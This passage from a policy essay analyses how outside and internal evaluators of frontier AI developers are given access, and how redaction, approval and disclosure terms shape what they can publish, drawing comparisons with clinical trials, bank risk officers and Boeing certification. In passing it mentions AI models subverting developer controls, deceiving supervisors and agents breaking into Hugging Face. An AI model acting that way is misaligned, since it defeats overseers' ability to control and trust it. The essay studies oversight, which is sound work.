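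| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One very large training run in the first phase | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A few models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

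The pilots are a large increase in the time evaluators spend inside AI companies. Apollo's team alone will spend about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's visit to Anthropic in March. The pilots also cover training, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine.

These access arrangements do not provide what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research describes its own access as "scoped". OpenAI's offer of "some of the same" resources is also narrower than Altman's September offer.

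Some assessors have more freedom within those limits than others. According to the part of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns. But it must work within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. That run is a sensible place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, but a problem that appeared only in a smaller run would be outside METR's scope.

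Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Testing explicit claims makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an adverse finding as opinion, because the developer has said in advance what should be true. However, the assessors may overlook a danger that no claim covers.

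Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker evidence about whether an outsider can report bad news.

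### Objections to the limits, and reasons for them

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

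Von Arx's main point was that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. The approval rule may also deter employees from raising concerns, because someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning would have to tell the company before talking to an evaluator.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims.

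Developers have good reasons for some limits. Charnock and colleagues note that people working on site will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and that their work takes up employees' time. Developers may also worry about discoveries that damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed two notable incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. The key did not give access to unreleased models, but the theft shows why a developer might prefer evaluators to use the developer's devices on its premises.

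Security justifies the rules on staff screening and equipment better than the rule on conversations. Once a developer has vetted an assessor and let them examine an unreleased model, a private conversation with an employee adds little risk of theft. Access to Slack is riskier because it contains personal information and secrets from unrelated projects, though OpenAI could open only the channels relevant to each assessment.

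Charnock and colleagues propose a clearer standard, under which evaluators would have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. They would also get any other information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by contrast, the company can simply decline. Transluce can then raise access disputes with executives and after that with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee if necessary.

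The limits may already be causing problems. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a small outlet, and "narrowed" could mean either that the pilot changed while it was running or that Apollo got less than it wanted. If the warning proves right, OpenAI or its customers may treat the lack of an adverse finding as reassurance, even though the assessors could not see enough to find anything.

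### Control over what a test runs on

Adan and colleagues provide a way to compare these arrangements. Their framework separates design authority, which is control over what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Combining the two gives four positions:

- **Extractive collaboration.** The participant contributes data, labour or tasks to tests that others design and run, as Kenya's AI Safety Institute did.
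- **Dependent innovation.** The participant designs the test but can't run or continue it without resources that someone else controls.
- **Constrained independence.** The participant designs the test and controls at least some of the resources, but has too few to expand or continue.
- **Execution without design.** The participant runs tests that others wrote. This position appeared only in the international joint exercises, where the EU AI Office is an example.

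African projects with only design authority were at most partially independent, which follows partly from the researchers' definition. Their study of three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes is more informative because it records who did each job. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Most of the network's ten members are from high-income countries, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain this division of work. But running the models may be part of leading an exercise.

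OpenAI's assessors mostly fit the description of dependent innovation. METR and Transluce choose many of their methods, but OpenAI controls the models and decides how much access to give. UK AISI seems to be in a stronger position because it has its own staff, budget and tests, but it does not control access to the models. The American request showed that losing access alone can be enough to stop a test.

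### The cost of being invited back

Evaluators who work inside a developer are more likely to discover problems, as METR's three weeks at Anthropic show, but they also have more access to lose. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on researchers who depend on industry's resources and feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their future access, even if nobody threatens them.

This pressure can affect an evaluator who cares only about safety. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds a serious problem and expects four more visits to the same developer, each with a 50% chance of a serious finding. If a frank report would create a 40% chance of losing all four visits, and with them two findings on average, it loses 0.8 of a future finding in expectation. Softening the report so that it does half as much good loses the equivalent of 0.5 of a finding now, so softening looks like the better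 choice.

But the same reasoning will apply on the next visit. An evaluator who softens every report gets only half the benefit from each future finding, which cuts the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 it gives up by softening today's report. Softening a report to protect access is therefore worthwhile only if the evaluator will be frank later, which is easy to keep postponing.

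METR's record suggests that a developer will tolerate some criticism. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic has continued to work with METR. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Anthropic had much to gain from appearing open. Outsiders would find it harder to identify evaluators who lost access after a harsh report, or who softened one to keep it.

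Developers could reduce the pressure on evaluators by agreeing to several assessments in advance, so that evaluators don't risk losing the next visit over a single report. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment and targeted investigations after serious incidents. They also list unannounced visits at the evaluator's discretion among the options for timing. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production work on site, often with legal rights of entry, while OpenAI's assessors have only the access granted in their agreements.

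An evaluation organisation could rotate its evaluators to stop them growing too close to the developer's staff during continuous access, but each new group would need training in the developer's systems. The developer would also need to give up its veto over individual replacements, except on stated grounds, because it could otherwise use the rotation to remove a critic.

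## Who controls what is published

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. In a footnote, it said that OpenAI had informally agreed to check only for confidential material, and that the review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

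Much of the report depended on such information. OpenAI had let METR read the model's raw reasoning and had told it about incidents inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misconduct, and OpenAI had no reason to suppress that conclusion. If METR had concluded from the same material that the monitoring was failing, only the informal understanding would have kept OpenAI from vetoing publication of that finding.

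### Written approval

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Under these terms, an assessor could use its work for non-commercial research if it disclosed nothing confidential and got OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of any non-public model, whatever the assessor discovered by using one, and the terms of the contract. On a strict reading, an assessor therefore also needed OpenAI's consent to disclose the approval requirement.

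A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date, so results from a finished model lose that protection at launch. But the definition treats each version and snapshot separately, so a version without safeguards, which the company never releases, would stay non-public, as would its results. Tests of such versions often give the best evidence of what a model can do. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

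OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Checking for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it gives the developer more control than the arrangement METR described, because a developer can call an interpretation it dislikes inaccurate.

The restrictions mostly apply to tests done before a model's release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said evaluators could publish tests of a released model without its approval. Results from testing before release needed approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included. A developer with that power can quote an evaluator's reassuring results and leave out the ambiguous ones.

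OpenAI does not seem to have cut much from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions.

### Redaction without a veto

Anthropic's agreement with METR treats conclusions and evidence differently. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's six embedded evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The first large report after the agreement showed that a company can remove a lot without having a veto.

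Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

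Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and METR concedes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that the unpublished case for its conclusions is stronger than the published one. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

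Anthropic did let METR disagree with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR described every redaction that was important to this conclusion.

METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, which let it correct an impression the public version gave. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible,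 but only someone who had seen both versions could have known how close the estimate was to two.

A standard statement about redactions is useful even when little is missing, because if an evaluator includes it every time, readers will notice when it is absent or worded differently. METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stated that, except where it said otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. According to METR's summary, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

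### Attestation, delay and internal models

Apollo Research negotiated more detailed terms for its pilot at OpenAI. It will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on testing, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

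That limit would be hard to enforce, because a developer that dislikes a finding can usually identify something confidential in the evidence for it and need not admit its motive. The right to describe the effect of a redaction is more useful, because Apollo Research can exercise it without proving why OpenAI wanted the cut. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot. According to EconoTimes, Apollo complained publicly in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This suggests that Apollo is willing to use these rights.

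Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs it is allowed to see. If the logs are inconclusive, it must ask OpenAI to formally confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

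An engineer may misremember, while a formal attestation puts the company on record, so a false one has more serious consequences for the company than a false casual answer. But attestation also gives the company time to prepare its answer. If the company refuses to attest, readers learn that something is missing but not whether it was a week without monitoring or a trivial detail. An evaluator could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and received on each subject, if its agreement allowed that.

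Transluce has editorial control over the report on its pilot with OpenAI, with two restrictions. OpenAI will see the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, even if one deceived the people supervising it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on the company but does not have to tell the public what it read.

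OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also provide for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. According to Constantin, the company had asked in September for time to address findings before they became public. Computer security has a similar custom. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix, then publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists.

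Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, such as a way round a model's safeguards. It makes less sense for a finding that a company's monitoring is inadequate or that a model has a dangerous ability, because publishing the conclusion gives an attacker little help. The delay can also last until after the decision that the finding should inform. If an evaluator reports a problem two weeks before a release and must wait 90 days to publish, customers will use the model for about 11 weeks before they learn of it. A fixed deadline prevents an indefinite delay, and a rule that the conclusion must be published by the release date would let customers learn of the problem before they use the model.

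| Agreement | Conclusions | Non-public evidence | What the evaluator can say about restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published terms, November 2025 | Need OpenAI's written approval | Confidential for two years, or longer if a trade secret | Contract terms are themselves confidential |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI could block those that depended on non-public information | Needed OpenAI's approval | METR disclosed the review and OpenAI's legal rights |
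| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR freely published its main ones | Anthropic could redact it | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI cannot seek cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; staff conversations need attestation or independent proof | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
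| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce decides, except on internal-only models | OpenAI may request redactions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The terms improved for evaluators within a year. Newer agreements give them more control over their conclusions, but developers still control most of the evidence.

### How the developers negotiated

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators' embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One measure under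 discussion was to have the companies' employees watch the evaluators at work.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a week later. The report's anonymous sources may have had a stake in the negotiations, and publicity would have helped the evaluators. Still, the redaction rights in the final agreements are consistent with the sources' account.

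Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. It is odd to make this exception for new firms, because they have less reputation to protect than established ones and more to gain from being invited back. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers about large cuts.

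According to Stan, one contract that Reuters saw said developers already let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. No published agreement gives evaluators nearly that much freedom, so a qualification may have been lost in the retelling.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good case for withholding some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A report that included the exact prompts for getting a model to explain how to grow a pathogen would do more harm than the flaw it described. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

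Evaluators would also learn less without confidentiality. A company that expected everything it disclosed to be published would disclose little, so evaluators would be less likely to find problems, even though any they found would be harder to suppress.

Evaluators can reduce some of the risk of leaks more easily than their negotiations with developers suggest. METR (2026) refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant, and gives only the people working on an evaluation access to its code. These precautions protect against carelessness and theft, so a developer that cites those risks has less reason to demand control over the report.

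Decisions about publication are difficult when the evidence of danger is also a trade secret. One of Reuters' sources said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic is an extreme example, because METR was examining how fast AI was improving AI, and the best evidence was information about how Anthropic improves its AI. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason if rapid progress is dangerous, and an outsider cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

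An outside reviewer who sees the unredacted text can check whether redactions are justified. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk and compared the public and unredacted versions. It found that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. A reader who trusts METR then knows that the redactions do not hide a different conclusion. When METR's own report is redacted, someone other than METR and the developer would have to make this comparison.

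### Publication by UK AISI and CAISI

Government institutes publish reports under their own name, but no law requires them to publish. UK AISI has no statutory basis, so ministers and officials decide its publication policy. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK government said that the institute would publish selected results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. In May 2024 the institute released results for five models identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The results showed that widely used models had weak safeguards, but readers could not tell which companies were responsible for fixing them.

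Members of the public can use the Freedom of Information Act to request documents from the department that houses AISI. But the Act exempts information that a company supplied in confidence if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of that confidence. It also has exemptions for commercial interests, national security and unfinished research. A developer's test results could fall under several of these exemptions.

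Britain already has a better rule for government social research. Under the protocol for that work, departments should publish a completed study within 12 weeks of agreeing its final version. A similar rule for model evaluations would have to allow security redactions, but officials would need to justify any delay.

CAISI's staff face legal restrictions that METR's do not. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and can lose their job. A federal laboratory that works with a company under a cooperative research agreement can also legally withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests. If CAISI tests a model under such an agreement, it can keep both the information it received and its own results confidential.

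The government can also block a report that the developer would accept. In June 2026, the White House instructed CAISI to pause its public reports, which required neither a statute nor a court order. Usually one party can block an outside evaluator's report, while at least two can block a government institute's, and an observer may not know which of them blocked it.

### What silence means

Suppose evaluators find a serious problem with probability p and, once they have found one, publish it with probability s. If they publish nothing when they find nothing, the chance that they are sitting on a problem when no report appears is:

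P(hidden problem, given silence) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

When evaluators report no problem, the probability that they found one is the chance that they found a problem and did not publish it, divided by the total chance of silence, which also includes cases where they found nothing. If 30 of 100 evaluations find a problem (p = 0.3) and half of those problems are published (s = 0.5), 15 of the 85 silent evaluations found a problem, or about 18%. If 90% of the problems are published (s = 0.9), the share falls to three of 73, or about 4%. If evaluators cannot publish anything, the reader's estimate stays at 30%.

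Readers rarely know s. Someone who thinks 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely can use the average, 0.7, which gives about 11%. Published contract terms help readers estimate s, because a requirement for written approval suggests a lower value than a right to publish conclusions freely. METR's independence note is useful for the same reason, although it could not show how OpenAI would have treated a damaging conclusion.

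The formula underestimates the chance of a hidden problem when developers tend to publicise good results. Suppose evaluators or developers publish 80% of clean results but only half of the problems. Of the 100 evaluations, 15 then found a problem that was not published and 14 were clean but unpublished, so an unpublished evaluation has about a 52% chance of having found a problem. A reader who knows that an evaluation took place, and that favourable results are usually published, therefore has reason to suspect a problem when the results do not appear.

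### Evidence from clinical trials

Drug companies also pay for and control many of the tests of their own products. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined the protocols of 44 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 contained other restrictions, so 40 of the 44 (91%) limited what investigators could publish. None of the published articles mentioned these restrictions. Protocols from 2004 contained similar terms.

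In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used files from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to examine the results of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
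|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had unfavourable or questionable results. Journal readers would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Eleven trials were published as if they were positive, and AI evaluation carries a similar risk, because an evaluator can publish a report on time and still emphasise whichever results look best.

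Neither study shows that a contract clause suppressed a particular result. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted the sponsors' rights but did not measure how often sponsors used them. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld their results or journals had rejected them. Together, the studies show that restrictions were common, that publication was badly skewed, and that sponsors had the power and the motive to skew it. METR, Apollo and Transluce have disclosed their restrictions, which the Danish trial publications did not do, but nobody can yet measure whether published AI evaluations are skewed in the same way.

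### A register of evaluations

Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because companies had to tell the FDA about them beforehand. For most medical research, there was no public list of planned trials. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been entered in a public register before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required sponsors of many trials to register them and post their results, generally within a year of completion.

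Registration also limits later changes to the question, because researchers must name their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large, publicly funded trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register that outcome, 2 of 25 did. The fall is large enough to suggest that researchers had previously chosen favourable outcomes after seeing their data, although better standard care may also have made new treatments look less impressive.

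The reporting of antidepressant trials also improved. When Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 for four newer drugs, researchers had openly reported seven of the 15 unfavourable trials, compared with three of 36 before. Six of the 15 were still unpublished. Compliance with the 2007 law has been poor. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the 4,209 trials that were due and had posted them at all for 64%, and that the FDA had not fined anyone.

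An equivalent for AI would be a register that an evaluator fills in before it gets access to a model. Each entry would state the developer, the question, the result that would count as adverse, the publication terms and the date the report is due. On that date the evaluator would post either the report or a statement that there will be none and who made that decision. Developers could object that an entry reveals an unreleased model. To address this, the register could accept a codename, as METR already uses, and keep the developer's name sealed until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever came first. Without the fixed date, the developer of a model that was never released would never be named.

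The register would make a developer look worse for withholding a report, even if no contract clause changed. In the first example, with p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, a reader who thinks there is only an even chance that any evaluation took place should read the absence of a published report as about an 8% chance of a hidden problem. If a register confirms that the evaluation happened, that probability rises to 18%, and to 52% if most clean results are also published.

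Doctors and researchers had a reason to register clinical trials because journals would otherwise reject their work. AI evaluators publish mostly on their own websites, where no editor can reject what they write. Large customers, insurers or governments could create a similar incentive by disregarding favourable evaluations that were not registered in advance. Someone would still need to check the register against developers' records of model access, since a developer that wanted to hide a bad result could otherwise persuade the evaluator not to register the evaluation.

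## Evaluation teams inside AI companies

Publication terms restrict outside evaluators, but developers ran 68% of the evaluations cited in their system cards. The reliability of those results depends on whether employees can report unfavourable findings to their employer.

An evaluation team inside an AI company has no organisational independence, because the company hires its members, sets their pay and the team's budget, and can dismiss them. The company can still give the team functional independence, as companies do with internal auditors, by letting it choose its tests, giving it access to every version of a model, and barring the people who build the model from editing its conclusions.

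Four measures can protect an internal evaluation team's independence. A reporting line to the board lets directors see results before the manager of a launch can soften them. A separate budget stops an executive from shrinking the team in response to a bad result. That budget has to include computing power, since the people training the next model want the same chips. If the board must agree before the team's head is dismissed, the chief executive can't act alone to remove a critic. A right to escalate lets any tester take a dispute above their own manager.

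The right to escalate matters most when results pass through several managers. Suppose a finding goes through three, each with an 80% chance of passing it on at full strength. The probability that it reaches the board at full strength is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the tester can go straight to a director, and does so half the time when a manager weakens or blocks the finding, the figure rises to about 76%.

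However, the company can withdraw any of these protections. They are also of little use if the directors don't want to hear what the evaluators find, and a director who owns shares in the company has some of the same reasons as the chief executive to want a launch.

### Who receives the results and who decides on release

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the report and colleagues' criticisms of it go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint directors.

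The one important exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create the risk anyway. A veto is sensible here because that argument is the most open to abuse. But the executives who want to proceed also write the report, so they can choose which argument to stress.

In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. As a founder, he has the standing to stop a launch, but he also has a large financial stake in the company and is responsible for its research.

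The policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and without going through their managers. At least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must also receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and Anthropic promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the channel covers breaches of the scaling policy, not misconduct in general. An evaluator who thinks a test was dishonest but within the policy would have to report it another way.

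Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which may be its best protection against misleading reports. If 200 employees each had a 1% chance of objecting and acted independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 87%. They would not act independently if they all feared the same punishment.

Anthropic has disclosed some of its own lapses. In 2024 it reported finishing a round of evaluations three days late and omitting basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well do so, but the change also shows how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing them. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July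 2026. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Without such a demand, outside review is compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluation results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees the process. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, it was meant to make recommendations to the full board, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Under terms that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring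 in October 2025, the committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and can halt a release even if the framework would allow it.

On paper, the committee's veto is the strongest board-level power at any of the three companies. But the committee relies largely on the company's leaders to brief it, and directors are unlikely to use the veto over a problem they haven't heard about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident (Fortune, 2026).

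The structure below the committee is less settled. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dividing the work could let evaluators work more closely with the engineers who fix faults. It could also leave them reporting to managers with launch dates to meet, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

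According to Google DeepMind's technical reports on its Gemini models, a group outside the model's development team runs "assurance evaluations" on test questions that the developers never see, and passes back only general lessons. This separation makes it harder to train a model to pass. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might review a response when a model nears a danger threshold, including one for AGI safety and one for responsibility and safety. It required a governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached a threshold. It gave no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent.

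These documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the teams' independence. They do not specify who sets the evaluators' budget and computing resources, who can dismiss the head of evaluations, or whether the board must agree. The companies also do not publish how often executives overruled testers who recommended delay.

### Risk officers at American banks

Banks have tried to give internal critics enough standing to restrain profitable colleagues, and the 2008 financial crisis tested how well this worked. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief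 executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by a bank's average share return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

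A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not be the reason it took less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in culture, but a change in a bank's attitude could still have affected both the officer's power and the lending. They also measured how much risk a bank took, not whether anyone reported bad news.

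Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly didn't predict better performance. This finding is also a correlation, but the two studies suggest asking where the head of evaluations ranks and whom they report to before asking how many people the team employs.

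### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Boeing then took over selecting and managing them. They had to apply the FAA's standards while Boeing set their pay. Their position was similar to that of an internal AI evaluator, except that they had a legal duty to the FAA.

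In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing had known of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

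The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, two years before the first crash. Boeing had the results, in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how often the pressure changed a decision, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of these representatives, or one for every 33.

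Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves each representative, representatives can speak directly to the FAA, and a manager who interferes with them exposes the company to fines. When the FAA interviewed 32 representatives in 2021, about a third still described an environment that did not support their independence. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

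In 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the representative had already judged that the aircraft didn't comply. The case is encouraging in that the regulator found out and could penalise the company. A tester at an AI developer who resists the same kind of pressure has no comparable support from a regulator.

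### Internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that boards need their own source of information. Directors mostly learn about risk from executives, whose work they are supposed to judge. Internal auditors who report to the board could give it a second account of those risks.

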